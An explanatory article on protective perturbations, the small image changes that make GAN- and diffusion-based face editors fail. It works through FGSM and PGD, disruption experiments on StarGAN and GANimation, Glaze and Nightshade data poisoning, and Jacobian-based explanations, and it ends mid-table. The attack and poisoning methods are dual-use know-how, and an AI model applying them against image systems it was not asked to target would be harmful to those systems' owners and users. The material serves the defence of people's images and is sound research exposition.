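# Using GANs to attack GANs: how protective perturbations work

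## Background: generators, adversarial inputs and who is attacking whom

A protective perturbation is a barely visible change that someone makes to a photograph before publishing it, so that an image generator fails when another person tries to edit it. Suppose a woman adds one to a portrait of herself and posts it. The portrait looks normal to anyone scrolling past. A stranger saves it, loads it into a face-editing model and selects "blond hair". The model would turn an ordinary portrait into a convincing picture of her as a blonde, but its edit of this one is visibly broken. Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020) demonstrated this in *Disrupting Deepfakes* on StarGAN, a widely studied face editor.

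The woman is the protector, the stranger is the manipulator, and the face-editing model is the target generator. Understanding why her trick can work requires some knowledge of how such generators produce images and why tiny changes to an input can make a neural network fail.

### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the design. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image came from the real data and not from G. The paper likens G to a team of counterfeiters and D to the police. Both networks optimise the same quantity in opposite directions:

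$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

E stands for an average, first over real images x and then over random inputs z. V is high when D scores real images near 1 and generated images near 0. Training therefore adjusts D's parameters (its internal numbers) to raise V and G's parameters to lower it. The game is zero-sum because one network's gain is the other's loss. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that it is called "minimax" because it has a minimisation over G on the outside and a maximisation over D on the inside.

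In practice the training program alternates between one or more steps on D and one step on G. The first generated images are so poor that D rejects them with near certainty, the term log(1 − D(G(z))) flattens, and G receives almost no signal about how to improve. Goodfellow and colleagues instead train G to maximise log D(G(z)), which leads to the same end point but gives a much stronger signal early in training.

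They also prove that the end point for idealised networks of unlimited capacity is a generator whose images have exactly the same distribution as the real ones. D can then do no better than output one half for every image, and V equals log ½ + log ½, or −log 4. Real networks have no such guarantee. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that with neural networks the problem is nonconvex in the generator's parameters and nonconcave in the discriminator's, so the classical conditions for convergence do not hold. This does not affect the manipulator, who needs only the finished generator and does not use D when making an edit.

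### Editing a given photograph

The original GAN generates images from random numbers. Editing a particular photograph calls for a conditional GAN, whose generator takes an image as input. Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, used one method for many such tasks, including colouring black-and-white photographs and turning sketches into pictures. Their discriminator receives both the input and the output, so it can penalise a realistic picture that does not match its source. When they withheld the input from the discriminator, the generator produced nearly the same output for every photograph.

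StarGAN adds an instruction. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *StarGAN*, write the generator as

$$G(x, c) \to y$$

where x is the photograph, c the instruction and y the edited image. The instruction is a label for an attribute value: hair colour is an attribute, and blond is one of its values. Earlier systems needed a separate generator for every ordered pair of values, which comes to twelve generators for four values. StarGAN covers all of them with one, because its training picks a new target label at random each time. The generator's loss, the quantity that training makes small, has three parts:

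$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \lambda_{cls}\,\mathcal{L}_{cls} + \lambda_{rec}\,\mathcal{L}_{rec}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{rec} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - G(G(x,c),c') \rVert_1\big]$$

The adversarial part rewards realism through the contest with D. The classification part rewards outputs in which a classifier recognises the requested attribute. With only these two parts, G could return a realistic image of a different person with blonde hair. To discourage this, the reconstruction part has the program edit the photograph, edit the result back to the original label c′, and compare the restored image with the starting photograph pixel by pixel. Choi and colleagues gave reconstruction ten times the weight of each of the other two parts.

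In G(x, c), the protector controls x, her portrait, only until she publishes it. The manipulator chooses c, the edit he wants, such as a smile or closed eyes. Ruiz and colleagues point out that the protector almost never knows his choice. Her success is easy to measure with StarGAN, however. According to *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), the model learns a deterministic mapping for each domain (a set of images that share an attribute value). The clean portrait and a given instruction therefore always produce the same edit, which can be compared with the edit of the perturbed portrait.

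Attribute editing changes features such as hair colour, age or expression. *From Single-modal to Multi-modal Facial Deepfake Detection* (Liu, Tao and Zhou, 2024) lists it separately from face swapping and from reenactment, which makes a face follow the movements of another. An attribute editor needs one photograph and an instruction, while a face swapper needs one picture for the face and another for the body and scene. The protected portrait usually supplies the face, and the protector then wants to prevent a recognisable likeness of her from appearing in a picture she was never in. A clean swap that shows a stranger's face is acceptable to her, whereas an attribute edit has to come out damaged or unchanged.

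Many generators contain an encoder, a stack of layers that shrinks the photograph step by step into a compact description called the latent code. The remaining layers build the output image from that code. In IcGAN, an editor that Choi and colleagues used for comparison, the latent code is a short list of numbers, and the system edits a face by keeping this list and changing only the instruction. StarGAN keeps a coarse grid of values that preserves the layout of the picture. Choi and colleagues suspect this is why it preserves a person's identity better than IcGAN does. The generator of Isola and colleagues also has skip connections, which carry fine detail, such as the position of edges, directly past the narrowest layer.

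Diffusion models produce an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. Unlike GANs, they use no discriminator in their basic training. Liu and colleagues describe them as the dominant way of making deepfakes today, ahead of GANs, so results on StarGAN concern an older kind of editor than a manipulator would probably choose now.

### Adversarial examples

Research on adversarial inputs began with classifiers, networks that assign a label to an image. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a classifier output a chosen wrong label. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In one set of pictures, the network labelled every altered version "ostrich", though it had recognised all the originals correctly. They named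 such inputs adversarial examples.

Random noise is much less effective than changes computed for a particular classifier. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the classifier still got 51 per cent right. Computed changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size. These altered digits also fooled other classifiers to varying degrees, an effect known as transfer. Error rates ran from 2 to 87 per cent, depending on the pair of models.

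An attack of this kind needs a limit on how much it may alter the image, which is the perturbation budget, ε. The most common version caps the change to each pixel separately:

$$\lVert \eta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here η is the perturbation, and the expression on the left is its largest entry, ignoring signs. In a standard image each colour value of a pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8 lets every value move up or down by at most 8 levels. Other versions limit the perturbation as a whole, for instance through the sum of the squared changes. All of these limits only approximate what people notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use the per-pixel cap in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, but call for fuller measures of perceptual similarity.

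Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a very cheap way to spend the budget, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

J is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is, θ is the network's parameters, and y is the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for every pixel value, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. On handwritten digits, one such step made a network misclassify 89.4 per cent of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. In that test ε was a quarter of the full range from black to white, so the change was visible, but people could still read the digits easily. In the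 same paper's photographic example, a much smaller shift, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, was enough to change the label.

FGSM trusts the gradient at the original image to remain a good guide over the whole distance ε, and often it does not. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method was built for speed and makes no attempt to find the smallest perturbation. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry and colleagues state the rule, which in slightly fuller notation reads

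$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

where xᵗ is the image after t steps, α the step size, L the loss and S the set of perturbations that the budget allows. The loop usually starts from a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient there, moves each pixel value by α in the harmful direction, and then applies the projection Π, which pulls any value that has strayed too far back to the edge of the budget. Take a pixel value of 120, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. However many steps push it upward, it stops at 128. (The rule climbs the loss, so "descent" looks like the wrong word. It is descent on the negative of the loss.)

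It is hard to know in general whether a search of this kind misses much better perturbations. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do significantly better. Their evidence comes from classifiers of small images, and the same may not be true of a large generator. Ruiz and colleagues adapt the procedure to generators by replacing the classifier's loss with a distance between output images, leaving the loop almost unchanged.

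### What the protector knows

Both methods need the gradient, and computing it requires access to the network's parameters. Researchers therefore sort attacks by how much the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the protector knows everything about the target generator and any defences around it. In the grey-box setting, as Ruiz and colleagues define it, she knows the generator but not the image processing applied before it, such as a blur of unknown strength. In the black-box setting, she does not know the generator's internals. She may be able to submit images and see the results, or she may have to compute her perturbation on a surrogate model she can access and rely on it transferring to the target.

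The meanings of these terms vary somewhat across the literature. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective uses of adversarial inputs, uses "grey-box" only for a protector who shares some component with the target, such as a publicly available encoder. Two papers that both report grey-box results may have tested rather different things.

Zhang and colleagues also observe that protection reverses the usual ranking of these settings. For someone defending a classifier, the white-box attack is the strict test, since a model that withstands a fully informed attacker should also withstand an ignorant one. The black-box attack is the strict test for someone protecting a portrait, because she can rarely inspect the service that will process her picture, and a white-box success shows only that the portrait is safe from a stranger who happens to use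 exactly the model she prepared for.

### Two meanings of "adversarial" and a reversal of roles

The word "adversarial" has already appeared in two senses. In "generative adversarial network", it refers to a contest during training, in which two networks' parameters change in response to each other. An "adversarial example" is an input made to cause a trained network to fail. The network's parameters stay fixed, and the attacker computes the gradient with respect to the image instead. The two senses are confused partly because Ian Goodfellow co-authored the founding papers on both.

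"Adversarial training" is ambiguous in the same way. *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models* (2019) uses the phrase for the contest inside a GAN. Mądry and colleagues use it for training a model on perturbed inputs so that it withstands them, which is the usual meaning in work on protective perturbations. Both senses of "adversarial" can apply to a single system. *NAG* (2017), for example, uses a GAN-like framework to model the distribution of adversarial perturbations.

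Moral expectations add to the confusion. Security research usually treats the attacker as the villain, but a person who adds a protective perturbation to an image is technically the attacker and also the one we sympathize with.

| Technical role | Ordinary attack on a classifier | Protective perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, who alters the input | An intruder | The protector |
| Model under attack | A face recognition system, say | The target generator |
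| Successful attack | A wrong label | A spoiled edit |
| Who gains when the model resists | The system's owner and its users | The manipulator |

Researchers use the word "adversary" for opposite parties. Ruiz and colleagues at one point use it for the person who adds the perturbation, which matches that person's technical role. Zhang and colleagues use it for whoever runs the unwanted model, and call the picture's owner the protector.

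It follows from the last row of the table that any technique that makes image generators steadier against small input changes, even one developed purely for reliability, also makes them better at editing protected portraits. The manipulator also has the advantage of moving second. The protector fixes her perturbation when she publishes the picture and, as Zhang and colleagues note, cannot re-optimise it afterwards. The manipulator can then blur or compress the picture, or try to remove the perturbation, before he runs the edit.

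## What a protective perturbation is, and what it is not

The budget allows the protector an enormous number of perturbations to choose from. Ruiz and colleagues write her choice as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\eta}\; L\big(G(x+\eta),\, r\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \eta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here x is her portrait, η the perturbation, ε the budget and G the target generator. L is a distance between two images, and r is a reference image she picks. She wants the η that moves the generator's output as far as possible from r. To bring the output close to r instead, she minimises L.

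The most natural reference is G(x), the edit the manipulator would have got from the clean portrait. Ruiz and colleagues call a disruption made with this reference "ideal" because it maximises the same damage they later measure.

PGD can do the search, and its random starting point avoids a zero gradient at the clean portrait. There, the squared distance between G(x+η) and G(x) is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and gives no direction to follow. Iterative FGSM runs the same loop but starts from the clean portrait, so it needs a small random change to the image first.

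The definition covers any image generator, not only GANs. PhotoGuard, for example, protects photographs against a diffusion-based editor. Zhang and colleagues place it at the start of the work on "immunising" pictures against editing.

### What the manipulator should get

What the manipulator sees depends on which reference image the protector chooses and whether she pushes the output towards it or away from it. If she pushes the output away from the normal edit, G(x), he gets a badly distorted image. Pushing it away from the input photograph gives much the same result with slightly less computation, since she does not have to compute G(x) first. She can also pull the output towards a fixed picture, such as a black rectangle, a white one or random noise.

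A perturbation can instead aim to pull the output towards x itself, so that the edit does nothing and the stranger who selects "blond hair" gets back the portrait he put in. In *Disrupting Image-Translation-Based DeepFake Algorithms with Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Yeh, Chen and colleagues named this the Nullifying Attack and the push away from the normal edit the Distorting Attack. They were responding to DeepNude, an application that turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. Its creator soon took it offline, but the source code was already public.

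Yeh and colleagues recommend nullifying when the owner wants to preserve the original picture, and distorting when she wants the tampering to show. For someone targeted with DeepNude, nullifying seems clearly better because the output is her own clothed photograph, whereas distorting still produces an ugly picture of her.

None of these aims concerns likeness directly. Against a face swap, a protector can instead measure distance with a face recogniser f, a network that turns a face into a list of numbers characteristic of the person:

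$$\max_{\eta}\; \big\lVert f(G(x+\eta)) - f(x) \big\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \eta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Zhang and colleagues describe two recent methods of this kind. AIR builds its perturbation with a face recogniser, and the perturbation is then used against face swappers that weren't used to build it. IDProtector uses a trained encoder against systems that generate new pictures of a person from a reference photograph. Another method in their survey, TarPro, steers a forbidden edit towards an outcome the protector has chosen.

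### The first experiments

In the founding experiment on protecting portraits, Ruiz and colleagues tested the idea in the white-box setting on four generators, only two of which edit faces. The face editors were StarGAN, with five attributes, and GANimation, which changes expressions through 80 "action units", small movements of parts of the face. The other two were pix2pixHD, which turned labelled maps of street scenes into street views, and CycleGAN, whose models turned zebras into horses and photographs into imitation Monets.

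Each perturbation was limited to a magnitude of 0.05, and the iterative methods took 20 steps of size 0.01. The paper defines a disruption as successful when a viewer would notice that the image has been altered and distrust its source. To count successes automatically, Ruiz and colleagues required a squared error of at least 0.05 between the edited versions of the perturbed and clean images. They chose this threshold by inspecting StarGAN outputs with increasing amounts of damage, so it reflects their judgement of what is noticeable.

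The paper calls its error measure L², which would normally be the root of a sum of squares, but here it must be a mean of squares without the root. For one-step attacks on GANimation, the paper reports an L² error of 0.017 and an absolute error of 0.090, and a root mean square can never be smaller than the mean absolute error. The figures also indicate that pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is customary for such models, because StarGAN's error of 1.525 would be impossible if they ran from 0 to 1. On that scale, a budget of 0.05 is about 6 of the 255 levels in an ordinary image, and the success threshold corresponds to a typical change of about 29 levels in the output.

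| Generator and task | Success, one FGSM step | Success, iterative FGSM | Mean squared error, iterative FGSM | Amplification (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN, face attributes | 100% | 100% | 1.525 | 25 times |
| pix2pixHD, street views | 96% | 100% | 1.110 | 21 times |
| CycleGAN, photograph to Monet | 22% | 100% | 0.802 | 18 times |
| CycleGAN, zebra to horse | 21% | 100% | 0.242 | 10 times |
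| GANimation, expressions | 0% | 34.9% | 0.046 | 4 times |
| GANimation, budget 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.9% | 0.098 | 3 times |

The last column is calculated from the published averages. For StarGAN, no pixel value in the input changed by more than 0.05, so the mean squared change in the input is at most 0.05², or 0.0025. The mean squared error of the output is 1.525, at least 610 times as large. Squaring inflates this ratio. The root mean square change is at most 0.05 in the input and about 1.23 in the output, roughly 25 times as large. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, so the typical pixel value in the edit changed by more than 60 per cent of the distance from black to white.

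GANimation looks much more resistant, though the success rates exaggerate the effect of a larger budget. Doubling the budget roughly doubled its mean squared error, from 0.046 to 0.098, but raised its success rate from 34.9 to 93.9 per cent. The average error was already just below the 0.05 threshold for success, so a moderate increase pushed most of the pictures over it. The amplification fell slightly.

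Ruiz and colleagues also compared the aims on StarGAN. With iterative FGSM, pushing away from the normal edit produced a mean squared error of 1.574, and pushing away from the input produced 1.444. The fixed targets produced much smaller errors of 0.694 for white, 0.532 for random noise and 0.335 for black. A fixed target limits the damage because an output that is already black, for example, can't get any closer to a black target. With a single FGSM step, the five aims produced similar errors, between 0.32 and 0.41.

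The ranking is partly built into the test, because the score is the quantity that the winning aim maximises. Nullifying would do badly on it. GANimation's normal edits differ from the input by a mean squared difference of 0.0215 on average. If a perturbation cancelled such an edit perfectly, the output would be about 0.0215 away from the normal edit, and the 0.05 threshold would class it as a failure even though the protector got what she wanted. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which aim the researchers had in mind.

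Yeh and colleagues and Ruiz and colleagues each presented their experiments at a computer vision workshop in 2020, and Ruiz and colleagues describe the work by Yeh and colleagues as concurrent. Yeh and colleagues trained CycleGAN models to turn a smile into a frown, black hair into blond, a full head of hair into a bald one, and a bare face into one with glasses. They also attacked hair-colour editors built on pix2pix and pix2pixHD. The nullifying and distorting attacks both worked on every model. When they ran a picture protected by the nullifying attack through the smile model four times, feeding each output back in, the person still did not frown, but the image quality got worse with each pass.

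Their default budget was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 51 levels out of 255 and eight times what Ruiz and colleagues allowed. A change that large is hard to call invisible, whatever the paper's stated aim. Nullifying may not always need so much, though. Yeh and colleagues suspect that a small perturbation is enough for the smile model because the edit itself is small.

Yeh and colleagues also found that random noise had little effect on the generators, just as with classifiers. They tried to copy attacks on classifiers by looking for outputs that the discriminator rejects, but this worked poorly. They reason that, by the end of training, the discriminator's gradient reflects only the subtle differences between real pictures and realistic fakes, so following it does not ruin the face. Using simple distances between images worked much better.

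### When the protector does not know the edit

All the success rates in the table assume that the protector knows the instruction c, which she almost never does. A perturbation that spoils one edit may not spoil another, and Ruiz and colleagues found that this was especially a problem with GANimation. That model produces new colours and an attention mask, which determines where they replace the old ones.

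The natural remedy is to look for one perturbation that does well across all the instructions. If the aim is to push away from the normal edits, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\eta} \sum_{c} L\big(G(x+\eta,\,c),\; G(x,\,c)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \eta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Ruiz and colleagues tried two ways of solving it. The iterative method takes each step against a single instruction, cycling through the list in order. The joint method adds up the losses for all the instructions before every step, so each step requires a separate generator run for every instruction. With GANimation's 80 action units and the 80 steps used here, the iterative method would run the generator 80 times, once per instruction, while the joint method would run it 6,400 times.

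At a budget of 0.05, a perturbation made for the wrong instruction succeeded on 45.7 per cent of outputs. The joint method succeeded on 53.8 per cent, and the iterative method, which needs less computation, on 75.6 per cent.

The iterative method also beat perturbations made for the correct instruction, which succeeded on 68.7 per cent and had a slightly lower mean error. This could not happen with a perfect search, because a search against only the correct instruction could also find any perturbation that works against all the instructions. Probably the single-instruction search got stuck short of the best perturbation, and switching instructions helped the search avoid this. The search also did worse with fewer steps. In the main experiment, PGD with the correct instruction and the same budget ran for only 20 steps and succeeded on 30.4 per cent. Some of GANimation's apparent resistance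 therefore came from stopping the search too early.

Nullifying perturbations, which aim to make the model return the picture unchanged, transfer between instructions much more easily. Ruiz and colleagues tested them on GANimation in a second experiment. Without protection, GANimation's edits changed the picture by a mean squared difference of 0.0215. A perturbation made for a different instruction reduced this to 0.00031, about 70 times less, and the joint method reduced it to 0.000017, about 1,300 times less.

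Yeh and colleagues saw something similar when they built one perturbation against four CycleGAN models at once. Nullifying still worked on all four, while distorting became weaker. They believe this is because nullifying aims for the same output with every model, the original picture, so the steps against different models reinforce each other. Distortions pull in different directions and partly cancel. The same reasoning would apply to different instructions for one model. So a protector who cannot guess the edit has good reason to prefer nullifying, at least against an editor that makes small changes.

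### Neighbouring techniques

Protective perturbations are easy to confuse with several other techniques that involve hidden signals in pictures or fake faces. You can tell each one apart from a protective perturbation by asking a single question.

A provenance watermark is a hidden mark that lets someone establish later where a picture came from or how others have used it. It does not interfere with the editor, so the stranger still gets his convincing blonde portrait. A protective perturbation, by contrast, has to work even if nobody ever checks the picture. In the formal scheme of Zhang and colleagues, provenance is the only branch of protective work where the goal is successful verification rather than the failure of the unwanted model.

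A deepfake detector examines the finished picture, so it can help people whose photographs were not altered before publication. But by then the fake exists, and Yeh and colleagues point out that a fake nude harms the person in it even if software later identifies it as a fake.

Distorting an edit does not necessarily make it easier for a detector to catch. Wang (2022), in *DeepFake Disrupter*, found that outputs that looked plainly unnatural to people could still pass automatic detectors, which evidently rely on different cues. A platform that screens uploads by machine might let a badly distorted face through, so "obviously fake" in this literature should be read as "obvious to a person".

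Cloaks against face recognition also alter the photograph before publication, but they target systems that produce a name rather than a picture. The cloaks Fawkes and LowKey shift a face's features towards those of a decoy identity so that a recogniser will not match it to the right person. An attribute editor such as StarGAN can turn a woman's hair blond without knowing who she is, so hiding her name from a recogniser does not prevent the edit. The distinction is less clear for a method such as AIR, which uses a recogniser to build its perturbation but still aims to spoil a generated picture.

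Protective perturbations are most similar to the poisoning of training data. A poisoned picture changes what a model learns during training, whereas a protective perturbation acts on a finished model when it is used, which researchers call inference time. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction between limiting what a model can learn from a picture and limiting what an existing model can produce from it.

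Glaze is a tool that artists use to stop others from copying their style, and its mathematics looks almost identical to the definition at the start of this section. *Glaze* (2023) gives the problem as

$$\min_{\delta}\; \text{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\, \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta| < p$$

where x is an artwork, δ the perturbation and p the budget, measured by how visible the change is. Ω(x,T) is the same artwork redrawn in another style T, such as van Gogh's, and Φ extracts the features that an image generator uses. The optimisation pulls the features of the artwork towards those of the redrawn version. But the damage appears only after someone fine-tunes a model on the altered works, that is, continues its training on them. The model learns the wrong style, and requests for the artist's manner produce something recognisably different.

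*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), from much the same research group, targets the general model that everyone shares. It alters pictures of one thing so that a model training on them extracts features resembling those of another. Fifty such pictures had a high chance of making the image generator Stable Diffusion SDXL draw a cow whenever someone asked for a car.

So few poisoned images are enough because even a training set of hundreds of millions of pictures contains relatively few of any one thing. In the set that Shan and colleagues examined, more than 92 per cent of concepts each appeared in less than 0.04 per cent of the image captions. Nightshade affects every user of the model, while Glaze affects only people who fine-tune a copy on one artist's work, typically using 10 to 20 images.

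Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, note a practical difficulty: both tools have to influence training that has not yet happened, on a model whose design the artist does not know. Someone protecting her picture against a published image-editing model can at least run that model on the picture and check the result.

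### A face swapper that must first learn the face

Some face swappers make the distinction harder to apply. In *Defending against GAN-based Deepfake Attacks via Transformation-aware Adversarial Faces*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2020) studied an open-source program that must train on many photographs of a woman and another person before it can put her face on that person. They used about 400 images for each face. The program has one encoder for both faces and a separate decoder for each. To make the fake, the manipulator feeds in pictures of the other person, and the woman's decoder draws her face with that person's expression.

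This sounds like a textbook case for a protective perturbation. There is an unwanted generator, a victim and a set of photographs that she could alter before publishing them. But when the manipulator makes the fake, the input is a picture b of somebody else, and it carries no perturbation. The definition's G(x+η) never occurs. If X stands for her photographs and θ(X) for the parameters that training on them produces, what she would like to solve is

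$$\max_{\eta}\; L\big(G_{\theta(X+\eta)}(b),\; G_{\theta(X)}(b)\big)$$

The perturbation now affects the generator's parameters instead of its input, so by the test question above, this is poisoning. It also takes far more computation, because evaluating one candidate η exactly would require training a new model, which took Yang and colleagues about 30 hours on a graphics processor.

As a shortcut, they ran PGD on the woman's photographs to raise the discriminator loss of a swapper they had already trained. During the optimization, they randomly resized, shifted and warped the photographs, because the manipulator's training program does the same and would otherwise weaken the perturbation. Then they trained new swappers on the perturbed photographs and examined the results.

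This helped, although Yeh and colleagues had no success with the discriminator, because it acted during training. A finished generator runs without its discriminator, but training uses the discriminator in every round. Yang and colleagues argue that when the photographs carry these perturbations, the new discriminator gets too far ahead of the generator, which then learns badly. Their training curves are consistent with this, as the generator's loss settled higher than usual and the discriminator's lower.

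The effect on the fakes was moderate. Yang and colleagues found that fine-grained noise in the swapped faces rose by an average of 59 per cent with a budget of 0.1 and 16 per cent with 0.05. Random changes with a budget of 0.1 raised it by 24 per cent, more than the computed ones did with 0.05. When the manipulator's program used a smaller network that the protector had not prepared for, the gains were slight, and the computed perturbations did better than random ones in only five of eight comparisons. Noise is also an indirect measure, because a grainy face can still be recognisably hers, which is probably the main harm to her.

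Whether the definition covers a face swap therefore depends on the software. Many newer swappers need only one photograph of the face and no further training. Her portrait is then an input to a trained model, as with StarGAN, and the formula at the start of this section applies.

A protector usually cannot tell which kind of program a stranger will use, and some researchers try to cover both. Zhang and colleagues list five methods whose developers tested them against both finished generators and systems that fine-tune on a person's pictures. An unprotected photograph has a different effect in each case. A finished model handles each picture separately, so a clean holiday snapshot gives the manipulator a usable face, but the perturbation in a protected portrait of the same person still disrupts edits of that portrait. When a program trains on the person's photographs, it learns from clean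 and altered ones together, and Yang and colleagues found that the generator's loss generally fell as the clean share grew. In that case, every unprotected picture of the person already online weakens the protection of new ones.

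## Why a small input change can move a generator's output so far

StarGAN amplified a crafted perturbation about 25 times, but Yeh and colleagues found that random noise had little effect on similar generators. An explanation of protective perturbations has to account for both facts. Very small changes are the easiest place to start because the mathematics is simple.

### The Jacobian

For a small enough change η, a generator behaves almost like a linear function:

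$$G(x+\eta) \approx G(x) + J\eta$$

J is the Jacobian, a table with one row for every output pixel value and one column for every input pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which one output value changes when one input value changes and the other inputs stay fixed. For a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the table has nearly 39 billion entries. Their values depend on the photograph and the instruction, which is one reason a perturbation made for one edit may fail against another.

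The largest singular value of J summarises the table in one number. It is the greatest length Jη can have when η has length 1, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The η that produces this greatest length is the top singular direction. The other singular values measure the effect of further directions, each at right angles to those before it, in decreasing order.

The Lipschitz constant is the corresponding number for the generator as a whole. It is the smallest K for which

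$$\lVert G(a) - G(b) \rVert \le K\,\lVert a - b \rVert$$

holds for every pair of images a and b. Ruiz and colleagues' results imply that StarGAN's K is at least about 25.

*Conditioning Matters* (2026), which deals with image editing by diffusion models, estimates the largest singular value of J by power iteration. The method starts from a random direction v and repeatedly replaces it with JᵀJv, rescaled to length 1, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. As this repeats, v turns towards the top singular direction. Software can compute these products without storing J.

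PGD works much like power iteration. If the protector wants to maximise the squared distance from the normal edit, her loss is approximately ‖Jη‖², and its gradient is 2JᵀJη. Each PGD step computes the same product as power iteration, but keeps only the signs and enforces the budget. It tends to find a perturbation that the generator stretches a great deal.

### A toy calculation

Suppose a single output value is a weighted sum of 1,000 input values, and every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02. The protector may change each input by 0.05. She raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the ones with negative weights, so every input contributes 0.001 in the same direction. The output moves by

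$$1000 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 = 1.0$$

which is half the distance from black to white on a scale from −1 to 1. If she chooses the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel. The average movement is zero, with a standard deviation of √1000 × 0.001, or about 0.03. Both perturbations change every input by the same amount, yet the crafted one is some 32 times as effective. The advantage grows with the square root of the number of inputs, and a photograph has a lot of inputs.

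This moves only one output value, though. To ruin a picture, she has to move many of them with a single η, and each has its own pattern of weights. If the toy generator has 1,000 outputs, each with weights of ±0.02, and the patterns are all at right angles to each other, then every singular value is about 0.63. She can still move one chosen output by 1.0, but the others then don't change, and no perturbation within the budget changes the outputs by a root mean square of more than about 0.03.

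If all 1,000 outputs instead respond to the same pattern, the largest singular value rises to 20, the rest are zero, and one perturbation moves every output by 1.0. Random noise typically moves each output by about 0.03 in both versions, so testing a generator with noise reveals almost nothing about how it will respond to a crafted change.

A generator is fragile when many of its outputs are sensitive to the same few input patterns. Several recent measurements suggest this is common. *JIVE* (2026) reports that random changes generally did not alter the final images of generative models, because most of a random change falls in directions with small singular values. *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators* (2026) directly compares random changes with changes along the three leading singular directions, both with a root mean square of 0.01 across the 3,072 numbers from which a model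 starts. The random changes left the images almost the same, while the changes along the leading directions were visible.

Those two experiments changed the starting point of image generation. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, a 2026 paper on encoders that take in photographs, found the same concentration of sensitivity in three well-known encoders, CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. A fourth, Barlow Twins, was about equally sensitive in all the directions measured, so concentration isn't inevitable.

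Finished perturbations also look less like noise than one might expect. Martin and colleagues found that Glaze and Nightshade concentrate their changes along the artwork's dominant frequency directions. That fits the Jacobian account, in which the effective directions depend on the picture. However, both tools are designed to disrupt training, not a finished generator.

### From the latent code to the finished picture

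A deep generator is a chain of layers, and its Jacobian is the product of theirs:

$$J = J_L\,J_{L-1}\cdots J_1$$

The largest singular value of the whole network is at most the product of its layers' largest singular values. *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (2026) states that, for networks in general, the Lipschitz constant grows multiplicatively with depth. Twelve layers that each stretched a change by only 1.31 times would together stretch it about 25 times. In practice, the product is usually an overestimate, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most.

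The encoder-decoder structure may explain why so many of a generator's output pixels are sensitive to the same input changes. Each number in the latent code depends on many input pixels, so, as in the toy calculation, many tiny, aligned changes add up to a sizeable shift in that number. The decoder then uses the number across a region of the output, so many pixels change together.

Training teaches the decoder to produce good pictures from the codes of ordinary photographs, but does little to constrain what it produces from other codes. If the code shifts far enough from the ordinary ones, the decoder still produces a picture, but that picture need not look like a face.

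Many generators also contain normalisation layers, which rescale features to a standard size. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that these layers can make the Lipschitz constant grow exponentially with depth, even when no weight matrix stretches its input. Their proof compares two nearly identical tables of input numbers. Some columns of the first table are exact combinations of other columns, and the second table departs slightly from this pattern. Repeated rescaling enlarges the small difference until the outputs are far apart.

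The theorem shows that a limit on every weight matrix is not enough to make a network stable. It doesn't establish that a trained face editor is this fragile, because the weights were chosen to produce this effect, the analysis mainly covers batch normalisation, and the experiments used classifiers.

Ruiz and colleagues took an existing attack on the latent code of variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, and applied it to each of StarGAN's 11 internal feature maps in turn. They used 10 PGD steps and a budget of 0.05 for every perturbation, and measured the damage in the output image.

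| What the perturbation was optimised to change | Mean squared error of the edit |
|---|---|
| Features at layer 1 | 0.218 |
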